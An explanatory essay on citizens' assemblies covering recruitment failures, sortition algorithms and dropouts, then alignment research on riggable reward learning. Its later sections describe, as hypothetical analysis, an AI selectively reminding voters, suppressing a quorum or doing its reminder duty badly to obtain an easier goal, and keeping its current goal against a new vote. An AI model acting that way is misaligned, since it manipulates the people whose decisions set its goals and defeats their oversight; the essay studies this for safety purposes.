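The Irish assembly sent interviewers door to door to recruit its members, rather than posting letters or drawing names by computer. According to the Citizens' Assembly, each interviewer received a district and a sheet of quotas, began at a random address, tried houses at fixed intervals and used a random method to pick one person in each household. Surveys often recruit people this way, but it leaves much to the interviewer's judgment. The assembly refused direct applications, and interviewers could not recruit friends or relatives together. They also had to turn away anyone who said they had campaigned, or intended to campaign, on a topic the assembly would consider.

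The Citizens' Assembly had to replace 53 members over its life. Replacing a member restores the quotas but brings in someone who has missed the evidence. On the abortion question, Laffoy decided that missed evidence was a greater problem than unfilled quotas, so after February 2017, with two weekends left on that topic, she stopped replacing people who withdrew. The assembly went into its April meeting with 95 members.

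Replacement resumed afterwards, and after the November 2017 meeting the assembly needed 13 new members by January, so the search ran over Christmas. In RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise*, the assembly said it had agreed to pay the recruiters more because the search was late and complex. Three recruiters found six of the new members properly. The fourth found the other seven by phone through friends and family. Three of those seven were from Cork, two from Dublin, and one each from Wexford and Louth.

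RED C had a check that should have caught this. Its call centre phoned people after they were recruited, and its 2016 questionnaire for these calls included a question about how the interviewer had first approached them. If the answer was by telephone or email, the caller was supposed to end the interview. The seven still reached the January meeting. The assembly's secretariat then made random checks on the new members and found that one had been recruited by phone. Laffoy raised the matter with RED C, whose audit traced all seven to the same recruiter. RED C suspended the recruiter and said it had found no other case.

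The seven were removed after they had voted, and their votes could not be taken out of the results. According to The Journal, 99 citizens were present at the meeting. If 52 of them voted for the proposal that passed with 52%, the other 92 members may have split anywhere from 45 for and 47 against to 52 for and 40 against. Laffoy decided that the assembly's report to parliament would describe the problem in full.

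The quotas did not reveal the problem, because one recruiter's friends and relatives can fill gaps for age, sex and social class as well as anyone. They are also likely to resemble each other in ways that nobody measured. The recruiter had to find unpaid members in a rush over Christmas, which is a plausible reason to take a shortcut even without caring about referendum rules. But a recruiter who did care could have done the same thing, which is one reason to have someone independent of the recruiter check the work.

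Anti-abortion campaigners used the affair to attack the assembly's earlier support for liberalising the abortion law, and called it an "unrepresentative sham". The seven had taken no part in that decision, and Irish voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban a few months later. The campaigners had a better point when they noted that, according to RED C's audit, a sample of 99 has a margin of error of 10 percentage points even with perfect recruitment. The assembly replied that it was an exercise in deliberation, not an opinion poll. That describes its purpose fairly, but gives little reason to rely on a majority of 51% or 52%.

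### Drawing the panel by algorithm

Having a computer draw the panel removes the recruiter's discretion, but it raises the question of what chance each volunteer should have. Suppose 150 graduates and 50 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 40, half of whom must be graduates. Each graduate then has a 13% chance of a place, compared with 40% for each non-graduate. No selection method can equalise these chances without breaking the quota.

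The calculation is easy with one trait. It is harder with seven, as in Climate Assembly UK, because each person counts towards several quotas at once, and it can be hard even to establish whether any combination of volunteers satisfies them all. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) tested an older method, a step-by-step rule of thumb, on nine pools of volunteers from real assemblies. In eight of the nine, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most 3% of the chance that a better method could have given them.

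In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a general solution. Their algorithm finds panels that satisfy all the quotas and gives each panel a probability, so that the volunteers' chances of selection are as equal as the quotas allow. It then draws one panel using those probabilities. "As equal as possible" can mean several things, and they first chose a rule called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later used Leximin to choose a balanced panel of 145 raters for training an AI model.

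Organisers can also make the draw public. They convert the probabilities into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, some of which may appear more than once. They publish the list without names and pick the winning number with lottery balls. A volunteer who is on 63 of the 1,000 panels knows that their chance of being selected was 6.3%. This makes it hard for an organiser to rig the draw, but it doesn't correct a pool of volunteers that was already unrepresentative.

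### Lying to get a place

Volunteers describe themselves, and some descriptions give a much better chance of being selected than others. Baharav and Flanigan show why with a small example, to which numbers are added here. A panel of 20 must have exactly 10 graduates and 10 city residents. The 2,000 volunteers are 500 urban graduates, 500 rural non-graduates, 999 rural graduates and one urban non-graduate. Each rural graduate on the panel adds a graduate but not a city resident, so the panel also needs an urban non-graduate to keep the two totals equal. There is only one, so at most one of the 999 rural graduates can be on the panel.

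Leximin is designed to raise the lowest chances of selection, which here are those of the rural graduates. It can do so only by putting the urban non-graduate on every panel. If a rural graduate pretends to be an urban non-graduate, Leximin puts both of them on every panel, which raises the rural graduate's chance from 0.1% to 100%.

The table applies four rules to this example. Minimax, which Flanigan and colleagues proposed in 2024 after identifying the problem, makes the highest chance as low as possible. Baharav and Flanigan's own rule, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both extremes by minimising the sum

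(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The fourth rule, from *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability.

| Rule | The urban non-graduate | An honest rural graduate | A rural graduate who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Minimax | 2% | 0.002% | 2% |
| Goldilocks | 32% | 0.03% | 22% |
| All valid panels equally likely | 29% | 0.03% | 25% |

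Minimax makes lying nearly pointless, but it leaves honest rural graduates with one chance in 50,000. In eight of the nine real pools, Minimax also gave at least one volunteer practically no chance of a place. In seven of the nine, however, Goldilocks kept both the lowest and highest chances within 10% of the best any rule could achieve. In its worst pool, its lowest chance was 30% below the best possible and its highest was 38% above. Leximin's highest chance in that pool was three and a half times the best possible.

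Baharav and Flanigan also proved limits on what a group of liars can gain. With c liars among n volunteers, a liar can raise their chance of selection under Leximin by as much as the order of c/n. Under Goldilocks, the gain is at most of the order of √c/n, provided that no type of volunteer is too rare. If a tenth of the pool is lying, quadrupling the pool while keeping that proportion the same halves the Goldilocks figure but doesn't reduce the Leximin one. The proof makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's traits. Goldilocks also limited what liars gained when the researchers simulated them following a simple rule of thumb.

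None of these rules can do much when a group has few volunteers. If a panel needs one member from a group with only three volunteers, their chances of selection must average one in three, so anyone who falsely claims to belong to the group will also have a good chance. The best remedy is to find more real volunteers from that group. *Maximally Random Sortition* also objects that the guarantee in the earlier theory behind Minimax holds in a simplified model, where the draw meets the quotas on average but not necessarily in every panel.

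These results matter most for opinion quotas. They do the most to correct the difference in opinion between volunteers and the public, but are also the easiest to cheat, because organisers can check an age or an address against a document but cannot check an attitude. A climate campaigner who ticks "not at all concerned" is counted in a group that few volunteers for a climate assembly belong to, which improves their chance of a place. If they are chosen, they also take a seat reserved for someone with the opposite view.

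Elstub and colleagues found that more members of Climate Assembly UK said they were concerned about climate change at the start of the assembly than in the recruitment survey. A few may have understated their concern to get in. It is at least as likely that members started reading about the subject after agreeing to spend four weekends on it, or that some people who withdrew were replaced by people who were more concerned.

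Inviting households at random limits this kind of cheating more than any algorithm does. Britain has roughly 28 million households, and about one in a thousand received a letter. A campaign with 10,000 supporters in separate households could therefore expect about ten invitations. An open call for volunteers would remove this protection.

### Choosing substitutes before anyone has left

Members often drop out too late for organisers to search for replacements, so organisers need to select extra people in advance. Some choose a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add places for groups whose members they expect to drop out. Climate Assembly UK took the second approach, selecting 105 members to match the population and five more from groups that were very small or whose members were likely to drop out.

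Assos and colleagues try to choose these alternates more efficiently. Their method uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulates the assembly 300 times with different people missing each time. It searches for the set of alternates that would bring the panel closest to its quotas on average, if organisers could pick the best substitutes from that set each time. This accounts for the possibility that one alternate may fill gaps in both education and age.

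In simulations where the method had the correct dropout chances, it needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as if every remaining volunteer had been on standby. A test against the actual dropouts in three American assemblies was less conclusive, and no method was clearly the best in all three. The estimated chances were accurate in one assembly, where the new method seemed to do best. In the other two, a version that treated everyone as equally likely to drop out did better, though one of those assemblies had only one dropout. The researchers had records from 25 assemblies but could use few of them for the estimates, because organisers had not recorded the same traits. They also lacked data that organisers believe to be important, such as how far a member lives from the venue. Even so, both versions usually restored the quotas better than current practice did, so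 an assembly with no records could still benefit by treating everyone as equally likely to drop out.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead chooses the original panel so that it should still have about the right size and balance after some people leave. Both approaches aim to meet the quotas, so both can miss differences that the quotas don't cover. If supporters of A are more likely to leave than opponents of the same age and education, the substitutes will match the people who left on every recorded trait, but the panel will still have lost some of its support for A.

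Assos and colleagues also assume that members drop out independently of one another, since they don't know each other beforehand. That is reasonable when the cause is illness or a cancelled babysitter, but the assumption would fail if a rail strike kept many members away at once, or if somebody with the list of members sent discouraging messages to the ones they expected to vote against what they wanted.

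## Why would an AI that takes its goal from a vote care who votes?

Someone who discourages certain members of an assembly from attending already knows which result they want. An AI that takes its goal from a vote seems to have no reason to prefer either result, because until the votes are counted it has no goal that the result could help or harm.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show how an AI can have a reason to care which goal it learns when one goal is easier to achieve than the other. If the AI tries to score as high as it can by whichever goal it ends up with, it will do better with the easier one. This happens when the AI learns its goal while acting on it, which is what "online" means in the title, instead of receiving a finished goal before it starts.

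### Learning a goal while acting on it

In the model, the AI alternates between taking an action and observing something, for a fixed number of steps. The complete record of actions and observations is a history. The AI chooses its actions by a policy, a rule for what to do next given the history so far. The environment is everything outside the AI that determines what it observes. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, but it gives each possible one a probability.

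A goal is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to every complete history. The learning process assigns a probability to each reward function given a complete history, written P(R | history). In a vote between goals A and B, the history includes the result, and a simple learning process would give A a probability of 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the AI maximises the score it expects by whichever reward function it finally learns:

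value of a policy = Σ P(history | policy) × [Σ P(R | history) × R(history)]

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over reward functions. A policy can raise this value by doing well at a given goal, as the designers want, or by making an easier goal more likely.

To isolate that second effect, the researchers average the reward functions themselves instead of the scores:

expected reward function = Σ P(history | policy) × [Σ P(R | history) × R]

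The learning process gives the AI a mixture of goals, such as half A and half B. The process is riggable if this mixture depends on the AI's policy, and unriggable if the mixture is the same for every policy from any point in the history onward. A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on the environment. The AI can then learn about the goal from its observations, but they can't change the goal.

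*Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, explains the difference with the example of a coin lying on a rock. You might visit the coin in an hour, and you want to know which side will be up an hour after that. A sensible plan is to start at 50–50 and then believe whatever you saw last. But if you are allowed to turn the coin over during your visit, you can follow this plan and still decide the answer yourself. In real learning, you cannot predict before you look which way your beliefs will move on average, but if you plan to turn the coin to heads, you can expect them to move toward heads.

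### The child who chooses which parent to ask

The researchers' main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent, and that parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The researchers assume that banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker goal is worth 10 and the doctor goal 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

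| What the child knows in advance | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None, since both parents give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | It may change the answer, but the child cannot predict how | Unriggable, but not uninfluenceable |
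| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The child controls only which parent answers, and does nothing to persuade either of them. Neither parent lies or changes their mind.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing methods treat people's preferences as fixed, and may therefore reward an AI for influencing them in ways that people don't want. This example differs from that more familiar worry because the parents' preferences really are fixed. A safeguard that only checked whether the AI had changed anyone's opinion would not detect the problem.

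### Paying for one answer and avoiding another

An AI with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse by the standards of every goal it could have. Armstrong and colleagues show this by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father. Asking the mother is the worse action by either goal, but the child does it because it also changes which goal is used to score the result.

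They prove that this cannot happen when the process is unriggable and the AI maximises its value. They also prove that any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice for some assignment of reward functions to its possible answers. A riggable process that behaves well does so because of the particular rewards at stake, and could stop behaving well if those rewards changed.

A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a worse case, in which an agent can ask a person whether they want heroin or give it to them without asking. If the agent gives it, the person's ecstatic reaction will lead the agent to score giving at 5 and asking at 7. If the agent asks, the person will refuse, and the agent will score giving at −1 and asking at 1. Asking scores higher than giving in both cases, but the agent gives the heroin because it compares the 5 it would get by giving with the 1 it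 would get by asking.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. The agent can collect money one step north of its starting square or a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west of the start, and the mother is two steps east. The money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its goal is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The agents learned by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning, and the researchers repeated each test 1,000 times.

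In one test, both parents would answer "doctor", and the agent had this information from the start. An agent that accepted the answer would go south and score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent instead learned to avoid both parents and take the money. This scored 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the mixed goal it still had, but −0.1 under the doctor goal, which was the correct one.

In another test, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother, got the answer it already expected, and walked back to the money, scoring 9.5. A banker would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, but the learning process scored the agent as a banker only after it had asked.

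These experiments are tiny, and the researchers chose the rewards to bring out the problem. The results confirm that an ordinary learning method finds the strategies the formulas predict, but they give no evidence about how often a larger system would face such a situation or what it would do.

### The same incentive in a vote

Suppose an AI will adopt whichever goal wins a referendum. The rewards here are invented for illustration. Goal A is worth 10 to the AI and goal B is worth 1, whatever else happens, and sending reminders reduces its reward by 0.5. As in the first section, 480,000 people favour A, 520,000 favour B, and half of each group votes without reminders. Reminders raise turnout by 5 percentage points among the people who receive them.

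| What the AI does | Votes for A | Votes for B | Goal it receives | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240,000 | 260,000 | B | 1 |
| Reminds everyone | 264,000 | 286,000 | B | 0.5 |
| Reminds only A's supporters | 264,000 | 260,000 | A | 9.5 |

The AI does best by reminding only A's supporters. As with the penalty for asking the mother, the reminders lose 0.5 under either goal, but the AI sends them because they change which goal it receives.

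The AI doesn't need to be sure that A will win. Since A is worth 9 more than B, the reminders are worth sending if they raise A's chance of winning by more than 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 5.6 percentage points. But a 5-point rise in turnout is more than ten times what Facebook's experiments suggest a reminder can produce. If reminders reached all of A's supporters and no one else, and raised their turnout from 50% by a third of a point, A could win only if about 49.8% of the electorate already supported it. The AI has an incentive to send reminders in any election where it can affect the odds, but with an effect that small, doing so would rarely be worthwhile unless the vote were very close.

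A quorum gives the AI something like the option of not asking either parent. Suppose the vote is void if turnout is below 48%, and the AI then works for an equal mixture of the two goals. Carrying out A's programme would be worth half of 10, or 5, assuming it does nothing for B. If the AI spends 0.5 on keeping turnout below 48%, it gets 4.5, compared with 1 if the vote goes ahead and B wins. By goal B, which the voters would have chosen, the true value is −0.5. If one of the AI's duties was to send out reminders, and turnout would fall short without them, it could get the full 5 by doing that job badly, without discouraging anyone.

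Whether the AI has a reason to make a vote fail therefore depends on which goal applies after a void vote. If the AI already has goal A and keeps it unless a valid vote replaces it, preventing a quorum achieves as much for A as winning the vote. If B stays in force, the AI gains nothing by making the vote fail.

### An unriggable process can still go wrong

An AI can have a reason to interfere with how its goal is chosen even if it cannot change the odds. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and normally its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI may choose to swap the goals, so that it will play white with the goal of black winning, or the reverse. Each goal has a 50% chance whether or not the AI swaps, so the expected goal never changes and the process is unriggable. But the AI should still swap,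 because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

The swap doesn't change the average, but it reverses the goal in every individual game. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing the two properties to results in medical trials. An unriggable learning process seems similar to a treatment that has no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment that has no effect on any individual patient.

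Something similar could happen if the city's street-management system from the first section chose whether a panel of commuters or delivery drivers would set its goal, before anyone knew whether fuel prices would rise or fall. If prices rise, commuters will want priority for buses and delivery drivers will want clear roads for their vans. If prices fall, each group will want the opposite. The chance of a vote for buses is 50% with either panel, so an auditor who looked only at the odds would find no bias. But people take the bus more when fuel is expensive, so buses are the easier goal when prices rise and cars are easier when they fall. The system always gets the easier goal by choosing the commuters.

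The grid experiment shows another drawback of an unriggable process. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the agent learned to ask the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2, but if the mother's answer is correct, its real average was 2.45, because half the time the parents disagreed and it pursued the wrong career. Similarly, an AI that takes its goal from a vote could use the panel that is easiest to convene instead of the one with the best claim to decide.

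Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. This offers limited reassurance, because the AI's best policy is the same under both. The uninfluenceable process can also assign odd goals. For the child with two unpredictable parents, in the world where both parents say "banker", it can assign one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal.

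An AI whose learning process is uninfluenceable can still manipulate people to achieve its goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI whose goal is to make its human teacher smile. The AI cannot change this goal, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs. Likewise, an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying an assembly's members would have a reason to fill the assembly with people who are easy to satisfy.

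### How hard is it to find the right voters?

The referendum example assumes that the AI can work out whom to remind. Computer scientists study how hard this is under the name "electoral control". Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, imagined a chairman who wants a particular candidate to win and can add or remove a limited number of voters. They deliberately gave the chairman more information than anyone would have in practice, including every voter's full ranking of the candidates. If the problem is hard for this chairman, it should be at least as hard for someone who knows less.

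A voting rule is called vulnerable if a fast method can recognise when control will work, and resistant if the problem is NP-hard. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem always avoids an explosion in computing time as the problem grows.

Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, the problem is easy because each voter adds one vote to one candidate, regardless of who else votes. The chairman counts how many votes their preferred candidate is behind and looks for enough unregistered supporters to make up the difference. Removing voters is just as easy. With only two options, the other rule that Bartholdi and colleagues studied is equivalent to plurality, so a yes-or-no referendum is just as easy to control.

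The other rule is Condorcet voting, which elects the candidate who would beat every other candidate in a head-to-head contest. With this rule, a single voter affects several contests at once. Suppose that the chairman's favourite, P, is narrowly losing to both X and Y. A voter who ranks X first, P second and Y third helps P against Y but hurts P against X. Whether this voter is worth adding depends on which others the chairman adds. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that both adding and removing voters are NP-hard problems under this rule. (The protection has a price, because Condorcet voting makes it easy to work out which rival candidates to remove, while plurality voting makes that hard.)

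A small change to a voting rule can affect how hard it is to work out which voters to add. If every voter approves a fixed number of candidates, finding the right voters to add is easy when that number is one, two or three, and NP-hard when it is four or more, according to *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010).

Even plurality voting becomes hard to control if voters come in groups. In *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, Bulteau, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that a television advertisement reaches a whole audience, including some of the other side's supporters, and that a voter may bring friends along. In their model, each voter the campaigner contacts brings in a known set of others. Choosing whom to contact is NP-hard even when no set has more than three people.

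In the proof, every available supporter brings two voters for a rival, but some supporters share companions. The campaigner must find a group of supporters who share so many companions that few rival voters come in total. This is as hard as searching a social network for a group of a given size whose members all know each other, which is a famously difficult problem.

Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) found in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* that making a candidate lose can be easier than making one win. If influence always runs both ways and each voter is linked to at most two others, there is a fast method for making a candidate lose, but making one win is still NP-hard. They also proved that no efficient method can get close to the smallest number of added voters needed for a win unless P = NP, which most computer scientists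 think is false.

These results offer less protection than the word "resistant" suggests. Bartholdi and colleagues warned that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among large problems and doesn't measure how often they occur. The difficulty often grows with the number of candidates, and most referendums and assembly votes have only a few options. An AI with something to gain also only needs to improve its odds enough to justify the effort, without finding the smallest possible set of voters or guaranteeing success. For the spillover between friends on Facebook, the practical obstacle would be predicting how the friends will vote, which these models assume the chairman already knows.

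### When turning out supporters backfires

With three or more options, an AI can also get a worse outcome by its own values when it persuades people who agree with it to vote. Suppose 100 people rank three goals, and the voting rule eliminates the goal with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices. Goal A is worth 10 to the AI, B is worth 5 and C is worth 1.

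| Ranking | Voters without reminders | Voters with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 29 | 33 |
| B, then C, then A | 31 | 31 |
| C, then B, then A | 40 | 40 |

Without reminders, A has the fewest first-choice votes and drops out. Its 29 votes go to B, which beats C by 60 to 40. If the AI's reminders get four more of A's supporters to vote, B drops out instead. Its 31 votes go to C, which beats A by 71 to 33. The four extra votes change the winner from those voters' second choice to their last, and the AI's reward falls from 5 to 1, before any deduction for sending the reminders.

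In the no-show paradox, voters get a better result by staying at home than by voting. A quorum can cause this even when there are only two options, as under Italy's referendum rule. It can't happen in a two-option majority vote without a quorum.

Condorcet voting would have chosen B in both cases, since B beats each of the others head to head. But it doesn't always avoid the paradox. As *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) explains, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, any single-winner rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give a voter a reason to abstain. With three candidates, some of these rules avoid the paradox, including maximin, which picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that the number of voters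 matters too, so a rule of this kind may avoid the paradox with a small panel but not with a large one.

The paradox makes crude mobilisation risky, but it is a weak safeguard, because an AI that can predict how people will rank the options can also predict when their votes will backfire. In the example, it could leave A's supporters alone, or remind B's supporters to vote so that A drops out first.

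### Would an AI really reason this way?

The argument holds only if the AI is pursuing a goal it hasn't learned yet, would do better under one result than another, and can affect who takes part. Whether an AI meets these conditions depends partly on its design.

An AI that pursues only its current goal would have a different incentive to interfere. If its goal is B and another vote is coming, it would have reason to keep B, even if A were easier to achieve, because an AI with goal A would do less for B. Switching to an AI that does not look ahead to its future goal could therefore replace one incentive to interfere with another.

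The AI could also treat the vote as evidence about a fact outside its control, such as what all million people entitled to vote prefer. Reminding A's supporters to vote would then gain it nothing, because it would know why they had turned out and would correct for that, as a pollster corrects for a skewed sample. This seems to be the best reply to the argument, and it is the idea behind uninfluenceable learning. But it requires a rule for inferring non-voters' opinions from the votes that were cast. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues more generally that an AI cannot simply observe people's preferences, so it needs assumptions linking what people do to what they want.

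Rules that look sensible can still give an AI a reason to manipulate what it learns. In one of the puzzles in *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It plans to work out which of two guards tells the truth, then accept that guard's answer once it is certain. If it suspects that the honest guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it does better by never becoming certain. Similarly, an AI told to accept a vote only once it was sure the voters were representative would have a reason to keep them unrepresentative.

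Treating a vote as evidence also raises a political objection. People usually expect a vote to settle a question, and an AI that put its own estimate of public opinion above the official count would be overruling the voters. An AI that follows the count leaves the decision with them, but it may have an incentive to influence who votes.

The commenter who described the heroin case found it strange that an agent would know in advance how its goal would change and not already take this into account. This is less strange for an AI bound by an official count, just as a government that knows from the polls that it will lose a referendum doesn't have to act on the result until the votes are counted.

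In the illustration, the AI preferred A mainly because A was worth 10 to it and B was worth 1. If designers could adjust the rewards so that A and B were worth the same to the AI, it would have no reason to send reminders. To do this, they would need to know how well it could achieve each goal, and they would have to update the adjustment whenever its abilities or circumstances changed. Even a small difference could give it a reason to send reminders. If A were worth 1.6 and B 1, reminders that reduced its reward by 0.5 would still leave it better off if they were certain to change the result from B to A.

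A more basic objection is that developers can train a system before they put it to work. If a developer trains a chatbot to follow a panel's vote, the vote is over before the chatbot talks to anyone. Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment, grants that learning and acting can often be separate phases like this. But it also gives a reason to mix them. People would like AI systems to ask questions when they are unsure what to do, and asking a question is an action. Some researchers want to go further. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which users would report how satisfied they were while the system was still learning, and their answers would adjust its reward function. The system's actions would then affect the people whose feedback sets its goal.

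Training a system with rewards also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward can shape a system's behaviour without becoming its goal. In the essay's sense, a system is a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. A system trained to carry out whatever the voters chose might learn to follow the result and not care about making the next goal easier. It would then not maximise the value in the formula, so the results on sacrificing reward would not apply to it.

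The essay covers only training methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly from rewards, without having it plan using a model of the world. An AI that plans ahead and scores its plans by expected reward is much closer to what Armstrong and colleagues describe. A system trained by the simpler methods might also come to plan for reward, if it understood its situation well enough for that to work, but the theory gives no estimate of how likely this is. The theory does show that an AI which maximises the value of a riggable learning process will sometimes have a reason to change who takes part.

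In principle, designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the AI follow the goal the process would have produced under a fixed default policy, for example if nobody had switched the AI on.

In practice, protecting the learning process from the AI conflicts with leaving it open to correction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process humans can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that to avoid this, designers must settle a great deal precisely in advance. A city that wants to vote again in five years, perhaps with new options or a wider electorate, cannot settle all of that beforehand.

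## Can a learning system change its own electorate without aiming to?

An AI that plans ahead may have a reason to change who votes if its learning process is riggable. A system can also change the group it learns from without such a reason, because people tend to stop using a service that works badly for them. The system then learns from those who stay. If this makes it better for them and worse for everyone else, more people leave and the imbalance grows.

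Suppose an assembly of 100 people meets every month to discuss a proposal, and an AI system summarises the evidence for them. Sixty members lean towards option A and 40 towards option B. The summaries explain the case for A slightly better, so B's supporters find the sessions more frustrating. After each session, 90% of A's remaining supporters return for the next one, but only 80% of B's do. Nobody changes their mind, and the organisers don't replace those who leave.

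| Sessions held | A supporters | B supporters | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 48.6 | 25.6 | 65.5% |
| 3 | 43.7 | 20.5 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 39.4 | 16.4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 35.4 | 13.1 | 73.0% |

These are averages, and chance would typically move the final share by about five points. Each session multiplies the ratio of A supporters to B supporters by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. The organisers might not notice the change after the first session, when six A supporters and eight B supporters leave. But if A needs a two-thirds majority, it would fall short at the start and pass after the third session. If the assembly had started with 45 members for A and 55 for B, A would lead after two sessions.

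Recruiting new members limits the change but doesn't reverse it. If six A supporters and four B supporters join after each session, the A side stays at 60 while the B side shrinks towards 20, and A's share approaches 75%. The newcomers are split between A and B in the same proportions as the original assembly, but those who support B also leave sooner.

### Does the loop settle down?

In the example, the return rates never change. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when they depend on how well the system works for each group, and the system keeps retraining on its current users. For each group,

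users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

As a system's error for a group rises, a smaller share of that group stays. Developers usually train a system to minimize its average error, so larger groups have more influence on the result.

In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers each per round. The system was accurate for both at first. Then random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and retraining improved the system for the larger group at the smaller group's expense. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group. This can happen even though both groups keep gaining newcomers at the same rate. For example, if 1% of one group and 50% of the other leave each round, the groups settle at 100,000 and 2,000 users.

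A simpler example shows why an equal balance may not last. Half the users want a setting of −1 and half want +1, and the system chooses the average of what its current users want, which is 0. Each user's error is the squared distance between the setting and what they want, so it is 1 for everyone. If the share who stay is e^(−error), about 37% of each group stay, and equal numbers of newcomers keep the two groups the same size. This equal balance is a fixed point, meaning that it repeats from one round to the next.

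But if one group becomes slightly larger, the average moves towards it, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. Under these equations, a small imbalance grows by about 10% each round until nearly all users belong to one group. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the groups are equal in size and have equal errors, the balance is unstable if improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the others. How much worse depends on how readily users leave.

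Faster departures can make the balance more stable. In the same example, a small imbalance fades if fewer than about 28% of users return each round. Most users are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, so the effects of earlier departures do not build up.

Following the majority is less stable than averaging. If the system chooses the median setting, it switches entirely to one group's preference as soon as that group has one more user than the other. A majority vote between the two settings would do the same. Hashimoto and colleagues show that an equal balance between the groups is then unstable, no matter how users respond to errors.

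"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proposes training the system for the least favourable mix of users within a set distance of the actual mix. This protects any group above a chosen minimum size, without anyone needing to know who belongs to it. In a test of text autocomplete with paid online workers, the method improved satisfaction among minority users. However, no training method can protect a group that has almost disappeared from the data.

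In later models, the outcome depends on how people respond. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) proves that when participation responds linearly to what people get from a platform, there is only one stable outcome, so a temporary loss of users should correct itself. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that rules meant to treat groups fairly in each round can worsen their representation over time. If people leave because of errors, equalising errors across groups can keep their representation balanced, but equalising a different measure may not.

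*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that must work out whether each user prefers popular or niche items. Users visit more often when it guesses correctly and less often otherwise. The paper proves that the two groups cannot both disappear, but that the system starts losing niche users when the share of users who prefer popular items is above a threshold. If the groups differ enough for the system to tell them apart easily, both stay.

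The threshold can move as people's behaviour changes. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, it started at 53%, and both groups' visits increased. It then fell to 49%, and the niche users began to leave, until eventually none were left. An early rise in both groups' participation therefore doesn't show that both will stay.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. This fits the model, but the data are observational, and niche listeners might leave for other reasons, such as finding a specialist service. Niche users also left in simulations of the model fitted to the platform's data, but this doesn't establish why the real ones did.

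### When people choose between systems

People who leave one system may join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses several services that each retrain on their own users. In the stable outcomes, each group uses only one service. This is better for users than a lone service that neglects the smaller groups, but each service learns from only part of the public.

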